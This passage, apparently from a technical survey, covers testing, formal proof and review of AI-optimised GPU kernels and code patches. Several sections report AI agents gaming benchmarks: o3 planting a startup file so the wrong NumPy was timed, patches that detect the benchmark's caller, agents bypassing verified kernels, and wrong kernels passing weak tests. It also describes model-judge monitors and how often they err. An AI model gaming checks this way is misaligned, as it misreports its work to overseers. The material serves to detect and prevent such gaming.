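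Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, instead based the tolerance on the errors of a correct kernel. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each test of the correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. The hand-picked tolerances were typically 100 to 200 times looser, and in one case 2,184 times. With the calibrated tolerances, tests on seven deliberately faulty kernels failed 82.4% of the time, up from 73.2%. False alarms on correct kernels rose from none to 20 in 1,882 tests.

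The false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because it was measured on the same correct kernels used to set the tolerances. For the 16-bit version of tanh, a function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the new tolerance is 0.000046, but 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Another correct kernel that rounded a single output in that range the other way would exceed the tolerance by a factor of ten. A tolerance should therefore be at least as large as the gap between adjacent numbers in the format at the output's size.

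Testers can check a tolerance by confirming that it accepts a second, independently written correct program and rejects a program with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing final step.

### Choosing sizes and values

Differential testing compares the new program's outputs with a trusted program's, and fuzzing automatically generates many varied inputs for that comparison. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar combines the two. He planted one typical mistake in each of nine kernels, and all nine passed a check at a single size. Varying the sizes and comparing the outputs with a 64-bit reference flagged all nine faulty kernels and none of 15 correct ones. When he added another pair of kernels and repeated the test on five types of GPU, every verdict was the same.

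The result shows that fuzzing catches these mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that real benchmarks miss them. One faulty kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. Any ordinary tolerance would reject that error on ordinary inputs, so the single-size check in the comparison must have been unusually weak.

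The softmax mistakes are more convincing. A GPU kernel often processes a row in blocks whose length is a power of two and fills any unused places with a padding value. In a softmax the padding must be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but one faulty kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the right answer is 1/3 for each entry, but the kernel divides by 4 instead of 3 and returns 1/4. A row of 256 fills its block exactly, so the mistake has no effect. This kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes and none of the ten tests with only regular sizes.

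Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared several ways of choosing inputs, using ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. Each kernel got eight tests per method:

| Inputs | Failed tests, faulty kernels | Failed tests, correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes only (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small, awkward sizes only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
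| Mixed sizes, with 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with many extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Sarkar recommends the small sizes as the routine test, but a test set needs mixed sizes too. The small sizes caught a faulty attention kernel in 25% of tests, compared with 50% for mixed sizes. That kernel leaves out a scaling step, and its error shows up at vector lengths of 8 or more.

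The last two rows mostly reflect a badly designed check. The harness counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the input contained a NaN and the reference also returned one, so the test could hardly distinguish correct kernels from faulty ones. The harness should count matching NaNs as agreement and report a failure only where the kernel's output differs from the reference's.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added a similar tool to KernelBench v0.1. It can draw inputs from several distributions, including some with occasional large values and some with only positive values. The tool is optional, so results on v0.1 may have been produced without it.

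### Tests based on known properties

When there is no trusted program to compare with, or it is too slow to run often, a tester can check properties that every correct answer must have. This is called property-based testing. For example, the output of a sort must be in order and contain the same items as the input, and the outputs of a softmax must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

A metamorphic test runs the same program on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as expected. Adding 5 to every input of a softmax shouldn't change the output. Reversing the order of a matrix's rows before normalising each row should only reverse the order of the rows in the result. These tests are good at finding errors that depend on position or on the size of the numbers. For example, a softmax that takes exponentials directly fails the first test if the shift makes an entry large enough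 to overflow.

*TENSURE* (2026) applies the idea to compilers for sparse tensors, which are arrays that are mostly zeros. The tool generates a small program, rewrites it into an equivalent one, and runs both on the same data. If the results differ, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of the programs, so the test can detect errors without knowing the correct answer.

Property checks are usually much weaker than a full comparison. A kernel that returned 1/n for each of n entries would pass every softmax test above without reading its input. Property checks are therefore best used alongside a reference, for instance on inputs too large for the slow trusted program.

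### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose an error affects 1 input in 1,000. The chance that KernelBench's usual five random tests all miss it is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 tests.

A tester can also use the calculation in reverse, to bound the failure rate after n tests have all passed. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n for large n.

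| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) gives an example from Sakana's published kernels. The kernel sums a column by repeatedly combining partial sums in pairs, but its loop stops one step early and loses half of the column. The program then applies GELU, which turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly zero. On the benchmark's inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so the final outputs nearly agree.

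The error would exceed the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum rose above about −2.7. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the largest difference between the two programs was 0.0005. If those outputs were independent, the failure rate on the benchmark's inputs would be at most 0.00075%. But a user whose data make the sums positive would get wrong answers for every output.

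Large arrays don't remove the problem either. One test may compare millions of outputs, which helps find errors that affect individual values at random, but it covers only one array size, so it counts as a single test for errors that depend on size.

### Benchmark tasks that cannot reveal errors

Some tasks give nearly the same output whatever the input, and no number of random tests will expose a faulty kernel on them. METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks from its 2025 study for this and related reasons. It filtered out tasks whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, hardly changed with the random seed, or were nearly uniform across the array. The 0.01 limit matches the absolute error that KernelBench allowed at the time.

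Several kinds of task failed these filters:

- **Expressions that simplify to a constant.** The average of a softmax over n entries is always 1/n, because the entries add up to 1.
- **Functions outside their useful range.** ReLU(x − 2) is always 0 when x lies between 0 and 1.
- **Averages over very large arrays.** The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, give or take about 0.0003, so a kernel that returned 0.5 would pass.

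METR also found recurrent networks that kept internal state between calls, and changed them to take that state as an input. It repaired some other tasks by varying the weights or the spread of the inputs, and says many of the removed tasks could probably be repaired too.

The Stanford lab did this in v0.1 and replaced a task only when it found no fix. For example, it moved an averaging step that had reduced a softmax's input to a single entry, and removed multiplications that had shrunk outputs to nearly zero. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged, such as those that reduce a large array to a few numbers, because real classifiers do the same.

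Both positions are reasonable, since METR wanted a reliable average speedup and the lab wanted realistic tasks. But a realistic task can still be a poor test of correctness. The repairs also missed some cases, including the three tasks Zhang and colleagues excluded because their output is always zero. A reviewer can find such tasks by running the reference code on several very different inputs. If the outputs agree to within the tolerance, passing that task is not evidence that the optimised code is correct.

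### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They took three generated kernels for each Level 1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the kernels from Sakana's system.

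The new tests were meant to cover missed cases, such as other array sizes and non-contiguous inputs. But KernelBench only requires a kernel to work at one stated size, so some of the failures may fall outside the task. The 31 points are best read as the gap between passing the benchmark and being safe for general use.

Biberstein and colleagues checked Sakana's Level 2 kernels with a proof tool instead of more tests, keeping the input sizes fixed. They found errors in 600 (8.6%) of the 6,988 programs that KernelBench's check had marked correct. The tool could not handle 1,872 of the programs and ran out of time on 1,175, so it found errors in 15% of those it could judge. The 600 programs come from 68 tasks and include many near-copies.

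They also ran Nvidia's compute-sanitizer, a free tool that watches a running kernel for memory and synchronisation errors:

| Kind of error | Programs | Also flagged by compute-sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misplaced synchronisation | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty exchange of values between threads | 73 | 14 |
| Reading or writing the wrong memory, or reading it before writing | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |

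The first three rows count violations of CUDA's rules. Some of those kernels may always give the right answer on one chip but could still fail on another. The last row is the firmest figure, because for each of its 226 programs (3.2% of the total) Biberstein and colleagues produced an input on which the output is clearly wrong. Compute-sanitizer caught every synchronisation error but almost none of the wrong computations, so a reviewer needs both the tool and a comparison of outputs.

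Neither study shows how often newer systems make such mistakes, because Sakana's kernels date from early 2025. Varied tests can still miss errors. Li, Song and colleagues run each kernel through up to 16 kinds of test, which vary the values, sizes, memory layout and number of calls. Of 12 kernels with planted errors, the tests caught ten and missed one with a stale cache and one specialised to a single size.

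Weak tests are also a problem outside GPU code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python projects. For 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong patch passed all the project's tests.

Zhu and colleagues describe how this happened in the plotting library seaborn, whose curve-fitting function has to ignore missing values. In the project's test, x and y are missing in the same rows. An accepted patch removes missing values from x and y separately, which works in that case. But if x is missing in row 3 and y in row 5, the two lists are still the same length and the function pairs the wrong values.

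### When the new test is wrong

A failed test is evidence against the new code only if the test is right. In the same study, Rajan asked a model to write extra tests that would reject the wrong patches, then ran them on the project's trusted solution, which failed 65 of the 105 tests (61.9%). One test checked that a Django function decoded HTML characters, but the function is meant to encode them. Another imported a class in a way that the test file didn't support.

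A model judge had read tests like these and approved them because they described sensible checks. Using only the judge's approval, Rajan would have counted 10 of 11 weak test suites as repaired. Discarding every test that failed on the trusted solution reduced that count to three. It rose to nine when the model could write another test after each rejection.

The check requires one run of the trusted program per test. Zhang and colleagues did this check before using their hidden inputs and dropped two of 1,000 input sets because PyTorch itself gave NaN, infinity or an error on them. The same check on Sarkar's extreme inputs would have exposed the faulty NaN rule before the rule rejected any correct kernels.

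Explanations of a failure also need checking. Zhu and colleagues print a layer-normalisation kernel and say that it reads uninitialised memory when it has more threads than numbers to process. But in the printed code, every thread first stores a value, which is zero if the thread has no numbers to process. The error they describe would occur only if the program reserved too little memory when launching the kernel.

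A test that passes on the trusted program must also fail on a version with a known mistake, which the tester can make by deleting a step or changing a constant. A test that does both can still be too strict. For example, if it requires items with equal keys to appear in the same order as in the old program's output, it will reject a faster sort that orders them differently. The different order is an error only if users of the original program were promised the old one.

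## Proving that the optimised code is equivalent

If the new code passes its tests, there is a limit to how often it can fail on similar inputs. A proof covers every input that meets its stated assumptions, however unlikely. Biberstein and colleagues used proof to catch the Sakana kernel that lost half of each column, an error that random tests on the benchmark's inputs would almost never have exposed.

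Testing every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Proof tools avoid this by analysing formulas that represent all the inputs at once.

### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result for every allowed input. This can be too strict, because the old program's specification may permit several results, such as different orders for items with equal keys in a sort. The new program then only has to be a refinement of the old one, which means that it may do anything the old code was allowed to do, but nothing else:

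- **Equivalence:** for every allowed input, the old and new programs have the same set of possible results.
- **Refinement:** for every allowed input, each possible result of the new program is one that the old program was allowed to give.

Compilers rely on refinement, which means that optimised code may do only what the original code was allowed to do. In C, if the sum of two signed integers is too large for its type, the result is undefined and the program may do anything. A compiler can therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". For the largest integer, the sum often wraps round to a negative number in unoptimised code, which then returns "false", but C permits either result. The reverse replacement would be wrong, because a program that always returned "true" could then do something else. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give this kind of permitted change as their reason for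 checking refinement rather than equivalence.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Translation validation compares a program before and after one optimisation. Lee, Kim and colleagues contrast this with the harder job of proving an optimisation correct for all programs (*An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*). Translation validation doesn't depend on how the new code was produced, so it suits code from a language model as well as from a compiler.

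Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a tool that does this for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Alive2 works on LLVM's intermediate code, a form between source code and machine instructions. Suppose an agent replaces the division x/2 with a right shift, which moves every binary digit one place to the right and is usually faster. For 8-bit signed integers, the check would run as follows:

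1. The tool writes the old code as a formula, old(x) = x/2 rounded towards zero.
2. It writes the new code as new(x) = x shifted right by one place, with a copy of the sign digit filling the gap.
3. It asks an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, for an x where old(x) ≠ new(x).
4. The solver can return x = −1. Half of −1 is −0.5, which rounds towards zero to 0. In binary, −1 is 11111111, and the shift gives 11111111 again, so the new code returns −1.
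5. The agent changes the code to add 1 to negative numbers before the shift. Now −1 gives 0, and −3 gives −1, as division does.
6. The solver reports that no counterexample exists, which proves the new version correct for all 256 inputs.

The original shift is also correct if x is never negative. With the assumption x ≥ 0, the solver would find no counterexample, but the proof would apply only to callers that never pass a negative number. A reviewer has to check such assumptions against the rest of the program.

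If the solver runs out of time or the code uses a feature the tool doesn't support, the result is undecided, which is not evidence of a bug.

Alive2 also unrolls loops only up to a set limit. If it unrolls a loop eight times, it can miss an error that first appears on the ninth pass. Even so, running it on LLVM's own unit tests revealed 47 new bugs. Errors can also enter later, when the compiler turns intermediate code into machine instructions. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues) applies the method to that step for 64-bit Arm processors.

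### Testing first and proving later

A test may take microseconds and a proof seconds or minutes, so an optimiser with many candidates should test them first. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken built this into STOKE, which they described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013). STOKE speeds up short, loop-free sequences of x86 instructions:

1. It makes a random change to the current sequence.
2. It runs the result on a small set of tests and scores it on wrong output bits and estimated speed.
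3. It keeps every change that improves the score and some that make it worse, so that the search can escape dead ends.
4. It sends candidates that pass every test to a solver.
5. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests and continues.

In the division example, −1 would become a test input after the first failed proof, and later candidates with the same mistake would fail that test without another call to the solver.

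In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) followed a similar order for all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks. Their agents, running on Claude models, wrote kernels in Kuiper, a language that checks proofs about a program before converting it to CUDA. An agent first wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's tests. It then wrote a specification and a proof, using the checker's error messages to correct them.

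All 100 kernels passed the tests and have proofs, though the proofs assume a few technical lemmas without proving them. People helped design the shared library that made the work manageable. The kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, so the project is weak evidence that agents can prove heavily optimised code correct.

### An automatic checker for GPU kernels

GPU kernels are harder to check because many threads run at once in no fixed order. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, handle this with a tool called Volta. It compares two kernels in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language:

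1. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, one thread at a time, until every thread reaches a barrier, where threads wait for one another.
2. It records the memory that each thread reads and writes. If two threads use the same location between barriers and at least one writes to it, the kernel has a data race and Volta rejects it.
3. If there is no race or deadlock, the order of the threads can't affect the result, so checking one order is enough.
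4. Volta now has a formula for each output of each kernel. It subtracts one formula from the other and checks whether the difference is always zero.

For a softmax of two numbers a and b, a simple kernel computes the first output as eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). A safer kernel subtracts the larger number, m, from both and computes eᵃ⁻ᵐ/(eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ). Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by eᵐ gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent.

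Volta proved equivalence for all four model-written kernels that Driscoll and colleagues report: three matrix multiplications by Claude Code and a convolution that a model had optimised over 13 rounds. Each proof took between 42 and 53 seconds. Volta also found data races in three kernels from a well-known Nvidia tutorial. Those kernels rely on thread behaviour that Nvidia no longer guarantees.

The proofs apply only to the stated input sizes. Volta also checks only the first block of threads and assumes the others behave the same way. One side of the convolution's output is 302,500 entries long and each block covers 128, so the last block along that side covers only 36. Volta would not detect an error in how the kernel handles that partial block.

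### Proofs written by agents

Some kernels need proofs that no solver finds automatically. An agent can write these proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agent.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) uses agents in this way to prove that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. The proof must also show that the kernel finishes and has no data races. The paper's example is a 300-line matrix multiplication with one missing barrier, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test on a GPU where the reads finish first. But the proof fails, and the failed step identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

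The team gave four models the same 24 kernels, covering 12 simple operations in PTX and CUDA. GLM 5.3 proved 19 of them, GLM 5.3 Flash 13, and the other two models six each. The failed attempts ended when an agent gave up or ran out of rounds or money, and none showed that a kernel was wrong. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a bug, especially when it comes from a weaker model.

GLM 5.3's proofs cost about $73 each, including failed attempts. That is nearly five times the $15 that Sakana's system spent writing a kernel in 2025. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $39 per proof, but it proved nothing harder than operations that process each number separately.

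To check that LARK doesn't accept everything, Zhang, Nie and colleagues made 42 faulty kernels by changing one detail in each, and the system rejected them all. They also tried ten human-written kernels from open-source projects and proved nine. The tenth had a real but harmless data race, because the program discards the value it reads. Nine of the ten kernels needed changes that affected their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit, so those results apply to the adapted code, not exactly to the published kernels.

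*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) requires the new kernel to match PyTorch's 32-bit results exactly. It uses a separate tool to check for data races and memory errors. The agents had up to five valid attempts at each of 30 KernelBench tasks.

| System and model | Numbers used in the proof | Proved | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, no model needed | Real | 4 of 4 kernels | 42–53 seconds each |
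| LARK, GLM 5.3, simple operations | Real | 19 of 24 kernels | About $73 per proof |
| LARK, Opus 5.5, merged operations | Real | 5 of 5 kernels | 107 million input tokens each |
| Browne and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 32-bit | 22 of 30 tasks | About 9 hours in total |
| Browne and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 32-bit | 11 of 30 tasks | About 14 hours in total |
| Kuiper, Claude models | Mostly real | 100 of 100 tasks | Not given |

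These rates aren't comparable across systems, because the tasks and guarantees differ. Martínez and Sorensen report that an earlier system, *ProofWright* (2025), proved equivalence for 14% of KernelBench's Level 1 kernels and memory safety for 74%.

In the study by Browne and colleagues, Opus 5 produced a kernel matching PyTorch's results on all 30 tasks, but the safety tool accepted only 23. The unproved tasks include both real errors and correct code. The tool rejected one safe matrix multiplication until the agent stated the array sizes explicitly, which did not change the computation.

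### Real numbers and rounding

Most of these proofs treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, because fast kernels usually add numbers in a different order from the reference code, and rounding can then change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. With real numbers both orders give 1, so a proof can accept the reordering.

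Proving that optimised code meets a real-number specification does not limit its rounding errors. Martínez and Sorensen describe a matrix-vector multiplication that differed from PyTorch's answer by up to 53.5 when it added the products from left to right. Kahan summation, a more accurate method of addition, cut the difference to about 0.03, although both versions satisfy the same specification.

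The one-pass variance formula would also pass, despite its rounding errors. A kernel with an undisclosed switch to 16-bit arithmetic could pass too, because Volta treats a conversion between number formats as leaving the value unchanged. A proof over the real numbers therefore still needs a numerical test alongside it, with a suitable tolerance.

Proofs that model exact 32-bit floating-point arithmetic catch differences that proofs over real numbers miss. Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that replaced x with 0 only if x < 0. Floating-point formats have a separate negative zero, which is not less than zero, so the kernel returned −0 where the reference returns +0. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes it on. The proof failed in all five attempts.

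But requiring an exact proof can also exclude useful code. Browne and colleagues make the order of addition part of the specification, which rules out many fast matrix multiplications. Their system also failed to verify a correct ReLU written with x ≤ 0, because the automation couldn't prove it equivalent to the reference's formula. None of the GPU systems in the table proves a limit on rounding error, which is often what a user most needs to know.

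### A wrong specification

A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. If a sort's specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification may also come from a bad reference. One KernelBench task takes a softmax over a single entry, so a kernel that only writes a constant is equivalent to the reference.

Agents may also avoid the proof. Martínez and Sorensen report that their agents repeatedly submitted code that called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel. Kuiper has commands that accept a statement without proof, which agents may use while drafting. The team searches finished code for these commands, and a person reviews each specification.

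Errors can lie outside the kernel and its specification. The tool's model of the GPU may be wrong, or the program that launches the kernel may break an assumption. Browne and colleagues prove equivalence for a version in which the threads run in sequence, so their result also depends on the translation to that version. LARK's model has unlimited memory, so it can't detect a write beyond the space that the real program reserved.

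### Equivalent code can still be slower

An equivalence proof doesn't show that the new code is faster. For example, GPT-5.5's running-product kernel could be proved equivalent over the real numbers, but its 4.3× speedup depends on test data whose product quickly reaches zero.

Even when a kernel has been proved equivalent, its speedup needs the same timing checks as any other. Zhang, Nie and colleagues report that their PTX kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. But one of the matrix multiplications needs only 17 million operations, which an H100 could do in about 0.02 microseconds at its peak rate. If the team timed the kernels at such small sizes, differences in startup time probably explain much of the gain.

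### When to pay for a proof

A proof is most useful when a mistake would be expensive and tests are unlikely to find it. Biberstein and colleagues found clearly wrong computations in 3.2% of the kernels that had passed KernelBench's check. If a developer faces a 3% risk and a proof costs $73, the proof saves money on average when a wrong kernel would cost more than about $2,400, assuming it would catch every such error. Better tests would lower the risk and raise that threshold. The calculation also excludes the time spent checking the specification, which may cost more than the proof.

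An automatic checker is worth trying first if it supports the code, since it may take less than a minute. Agent-written proofs make more sense for a kernel that many programs share, or one with complicated communication between threads. If the code changes every week, the developer would need to prove each version again, but could reuse the specification as long as the required result stayed the same.

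## Reviewing the change: code reading, model judges and human reviewers

Tests and proofs check only what someone specified. A patch can pass them all even if it deletes a feature that no test covers or speeds up a copy of the program that nobody will install. A person who reads the change can notice such problems by asking why it is correct for the new code to do less work than the old code.

Reading a code change takes longer than running a test, and two readers may disagree. Developers therefore give much of the reading to language models, called model judges, and then need to check how often the judges are wrong.

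### A reading order for a patch

The first step below takes seconds and can end the review:

1. Look for edits to the tests, to the harness or to anything that runs before the program starts.
2. Profile the old and new programs to see where the time went.
3. List the work that the new code no longer does, and find out why each omission is safe.
4. Read every new branch that depends on a size, a constant or a data type.
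5. Look for new global state, such as stored results or replaced functions, that remains after a call ends.

In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) describe patches that gamed their benchmark, GSO. One patch, by OpenAI's o3, would have failed the first step. It added a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python runs automatically at startup. The file removed the repository from Python's search path, loaded the copy of NumPy already installed on the machine and replaced one of its functions. The benchmark then timed that copy instead of the code o3 was supposed to improve.

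The second step needs a profiler that records compiled code. Deng and colleagues point out that Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, shows only Python functions. In one NumPy task, creating C objects one at a time took 80% of the time, which cProfile can't show. They instead use py-spy, which records the active functions, including compiled ones, 100 times a second. Ten seconds of this gives 1,000 samples, so a function that takes 5% of the time appears in about 50 of them.

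The reviewer can then compare the profile with the claimed speedup. If the patch changes only a function that accounts for 30% of the samples, the whole program can't become more than 1.43× as fast. A larger measured gain must come from something else, which the reviewer has to find.

Whenever a program created a certain kind of class, Pydantic, a library that checks data, examined every active function call to find out which module the request came from. A developer had suggested looking up only the relevant call. A Gemini model instead deleted the whole step that registered the new class under that module. Shetty and Jain report that creating a class became almost instant, but Python could no longer save such objects with its standard pickle tool, which the benchmark's tests did not check.

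Reviewers can catch some of these losses by running the project's own tests. To save time, Deng and colleagues use a tool that selects only the tests a change affects. On GSO, this cut the number of tests by 66% to 99%.

The fourth step covers legitimate specialisation as well as shortcuts, so the reviewer has to check whether the condition guarantees a correct result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a condition that doesn't. Hugging Face's Datasets library can select rows from a table by their positions, and this is about 100 times faster if the positions are consecutive. The expert's patch compares the whole list of positions with a counter once, while Sonnet's patch checks only the first, middle and last positions. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes Sonnet's check, so the user gets row 3 instead of row 7.

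Random lists almost never pass the check, so random tests won't expose the error. But if a user takes 1,000 consecutive positions and swaps two at random, the check misses the swap unless it involves one of the three positions the check examines. The user therefore gets rows in the wrong order 99.4% of the time.

A branch that depends on what called the code is more suspicious than one that depends on size. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) reports patches that sped up the work only when they detected that a benchmark was timing them, for instance by checking the calling function's name. Its rule is that an optimisation should never need to identify its caller, whereas tuning to a size or data type is common in ordinary performance patches. A text search can't apply this rule reliably, because the suggested Pydantic fix also looks up the caller, but does so to get information the library needs to register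 the class.

### When reviewers can disagree

A patch GPT-5 wrote for NumPy's exponential function is harder to classify. It adds global state and replaces the public function with a Python one that looks up half-precision inputs in a stored table and passes other inputs to the original. Half-precision numbers have only 65,536 possible bit patterns, so the table can hold the right answer for each one.

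Shetty and Jain call this reward hacking, because it speeds up only the case that some tests use and bypasses NumPy's normal machinery. The expert's patch added proper half-precision code inside NumPy. As printed, GPT-5's version also changes behaviour, because it would turn a half-precision pandas column into a plain array and lose the row labels. A maintainer would have good reason to reject it, but it is closer to poor engineering than to a false speedup, since users with plain half-precision arrays could get a real gain.

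### How GSO's HackDetector works

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain added a model judge called HackDetector to GSO. It works in four steps:

1. A patch passes GSO's correctness and performance tests.
2. The system puts together a case file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric, which is a short set of criteria for telling an improvement from gaming.
3. It sends the file to GPT-5 several times. Each time, GPT-5 independently returns a verdict and its reasons.
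4. The majority verdict becomes the label. The share of verdicts that agree with it becomes the confidence, so four out of five gives 80%.

This confidence measures GPT-5's consistency, not its accuracy. If each verdict had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 99% of the time. But a model that misreads a patch once is likely to misread it again, so the real improvement is probably much smaller.

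Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand and used them to refine the rubric. They give no error rate, and checking flagged patches can't show how many hacks the detector missed.

To measure how often agents gamed the benchmark, they ran the detector on attempts by recent models, including attempts that had failed the tests:

| Flagged attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
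| All, average over models | 30% |
| Those that also passed the correctness tests, average | 18% |
| Those that also passed the correctness tests, o3 | Up to 30% |
| Those that also reached 95% of the expert's speedup | 1–5% |

On these averages, the correctness tests caught only about 40% of the flagged attempts. The speed requirement removed most of the rest, because crude tricks rarely match an expert's speedup.

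The remaining 1–5% can still distort a model's score, because it is a share of all attempts, not just the successful ones. If a model passes 10% of the tasks and half of those passes are hacks, 5% of its attempts are hacks but its score is twice what it should be. When Shetty and Jain penalised flagged patches, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

These rates may not apply to newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* lists a GSO pass rate of 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, 5% of all attempts would equal about a ninth of the passing attempts. GSO's leaderboard now includes a hack-adjusted score next to the ordinary one. GSO (2025) also released its logs and transcripts in December, so outsiders can check individual verdicts.

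### Two judges and 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues used two model judges as a final check on the 453 KernelBench kernels that had passed their hidden tests and still beat PyTorch with TF32 switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the reference code, the kernel and its measured speed and memory use, then labelled the kernel legitimate, uncertain or one of three kinds of hack.

| Verdict | Kernels |
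|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The team then reviewed the six kernels by hand and classed four as hacks and two as legitimate. The two legitimate kernels had loops fixed at the benchmark's sizes. The judges, which had been told to check whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, had rejected both. That standard is stricter than the benchmark's requirement.

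The clearest hack was a kernel by Kimi K2.6 that scored 8.3×. It was supposed to multiply each number in a table by the target value for its column, then average a loss over the table, but it used the target for the row instead. With random inputs, averaging a billion entries gave almost the same result, so the kernel passed all four hidden tests.

Two of the other three are debatable. One kernel starts a neural network from zeros, whereas the reference starts it from random numbers and so gives a slightly different answer each time. That kernel gained only 2%. The other is the running-product kernel that stops once the product reaches zero. Claude wrongly claimed that it would leave zeros in the output even when the product never reached zero, but the loop stops only at zero. GPT-5.5 validly objected that an infinity or NaN later in the row should change the result. Anyone who acts on a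 judge's verdict should therefore read its reasons too.

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, but mostly because both accepted nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only about 0.18 on these counts.

The published rate of 0.9% (4 of 453) may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues say that the eight kernels flagged only by Claude contain incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. If these are included, the rate rises to 2.6%, and 12 of Claude's 14 flags count as correct instead of 4. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 separate flags concerned NaN and other edge cases, which matter to only some users.

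### Why most flags can be wrong

When hacks are rare, most of the alarms that even a good judge raises are false. The table shows the results for a hypothetical judge that flags 90% of hacks (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest submissions (its specificity), given 10,000 submissions at two rates of hacking. The higher rate is the share that Lin and colleagues rejected in SOL-ExecBench, and the lower is Zhang and colleagues' rate for kernels that had already passed stricter tests.

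| | 14.5% are hacks | 0.9% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,450 | 90 |
| Hacks flagged | 1,305 | 81 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 428 | 496 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 14% |
| Hacks missed | 145 | 9 |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many honest submissions that 5% of them far outnumber the hacks. A judge that runs after good automatic tests will usually get a mix like the second, because the tests have already removed most of the hacks.

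Such a judge is still useful for deciding which submissions people should read. At 15 minutes each, reading all 10,000 submissions would take 2,500 hours, while reading the 577 flagged ones in the second column would take 144 hours. But automatically rejecting everything it flags would throw out about six honest submissions for every hack.

A judge's published accuracy also depends on the share of hacks in the test set. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) compares judges with human labels and reports a "detection rate", which is a macro F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for honest code. The judge in the table would score 0.92 on a test set with 50% hacks but 0.61 on one with 0.9%. To use such a score, a reader needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that test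 set.

### A wrongly flagged kernel

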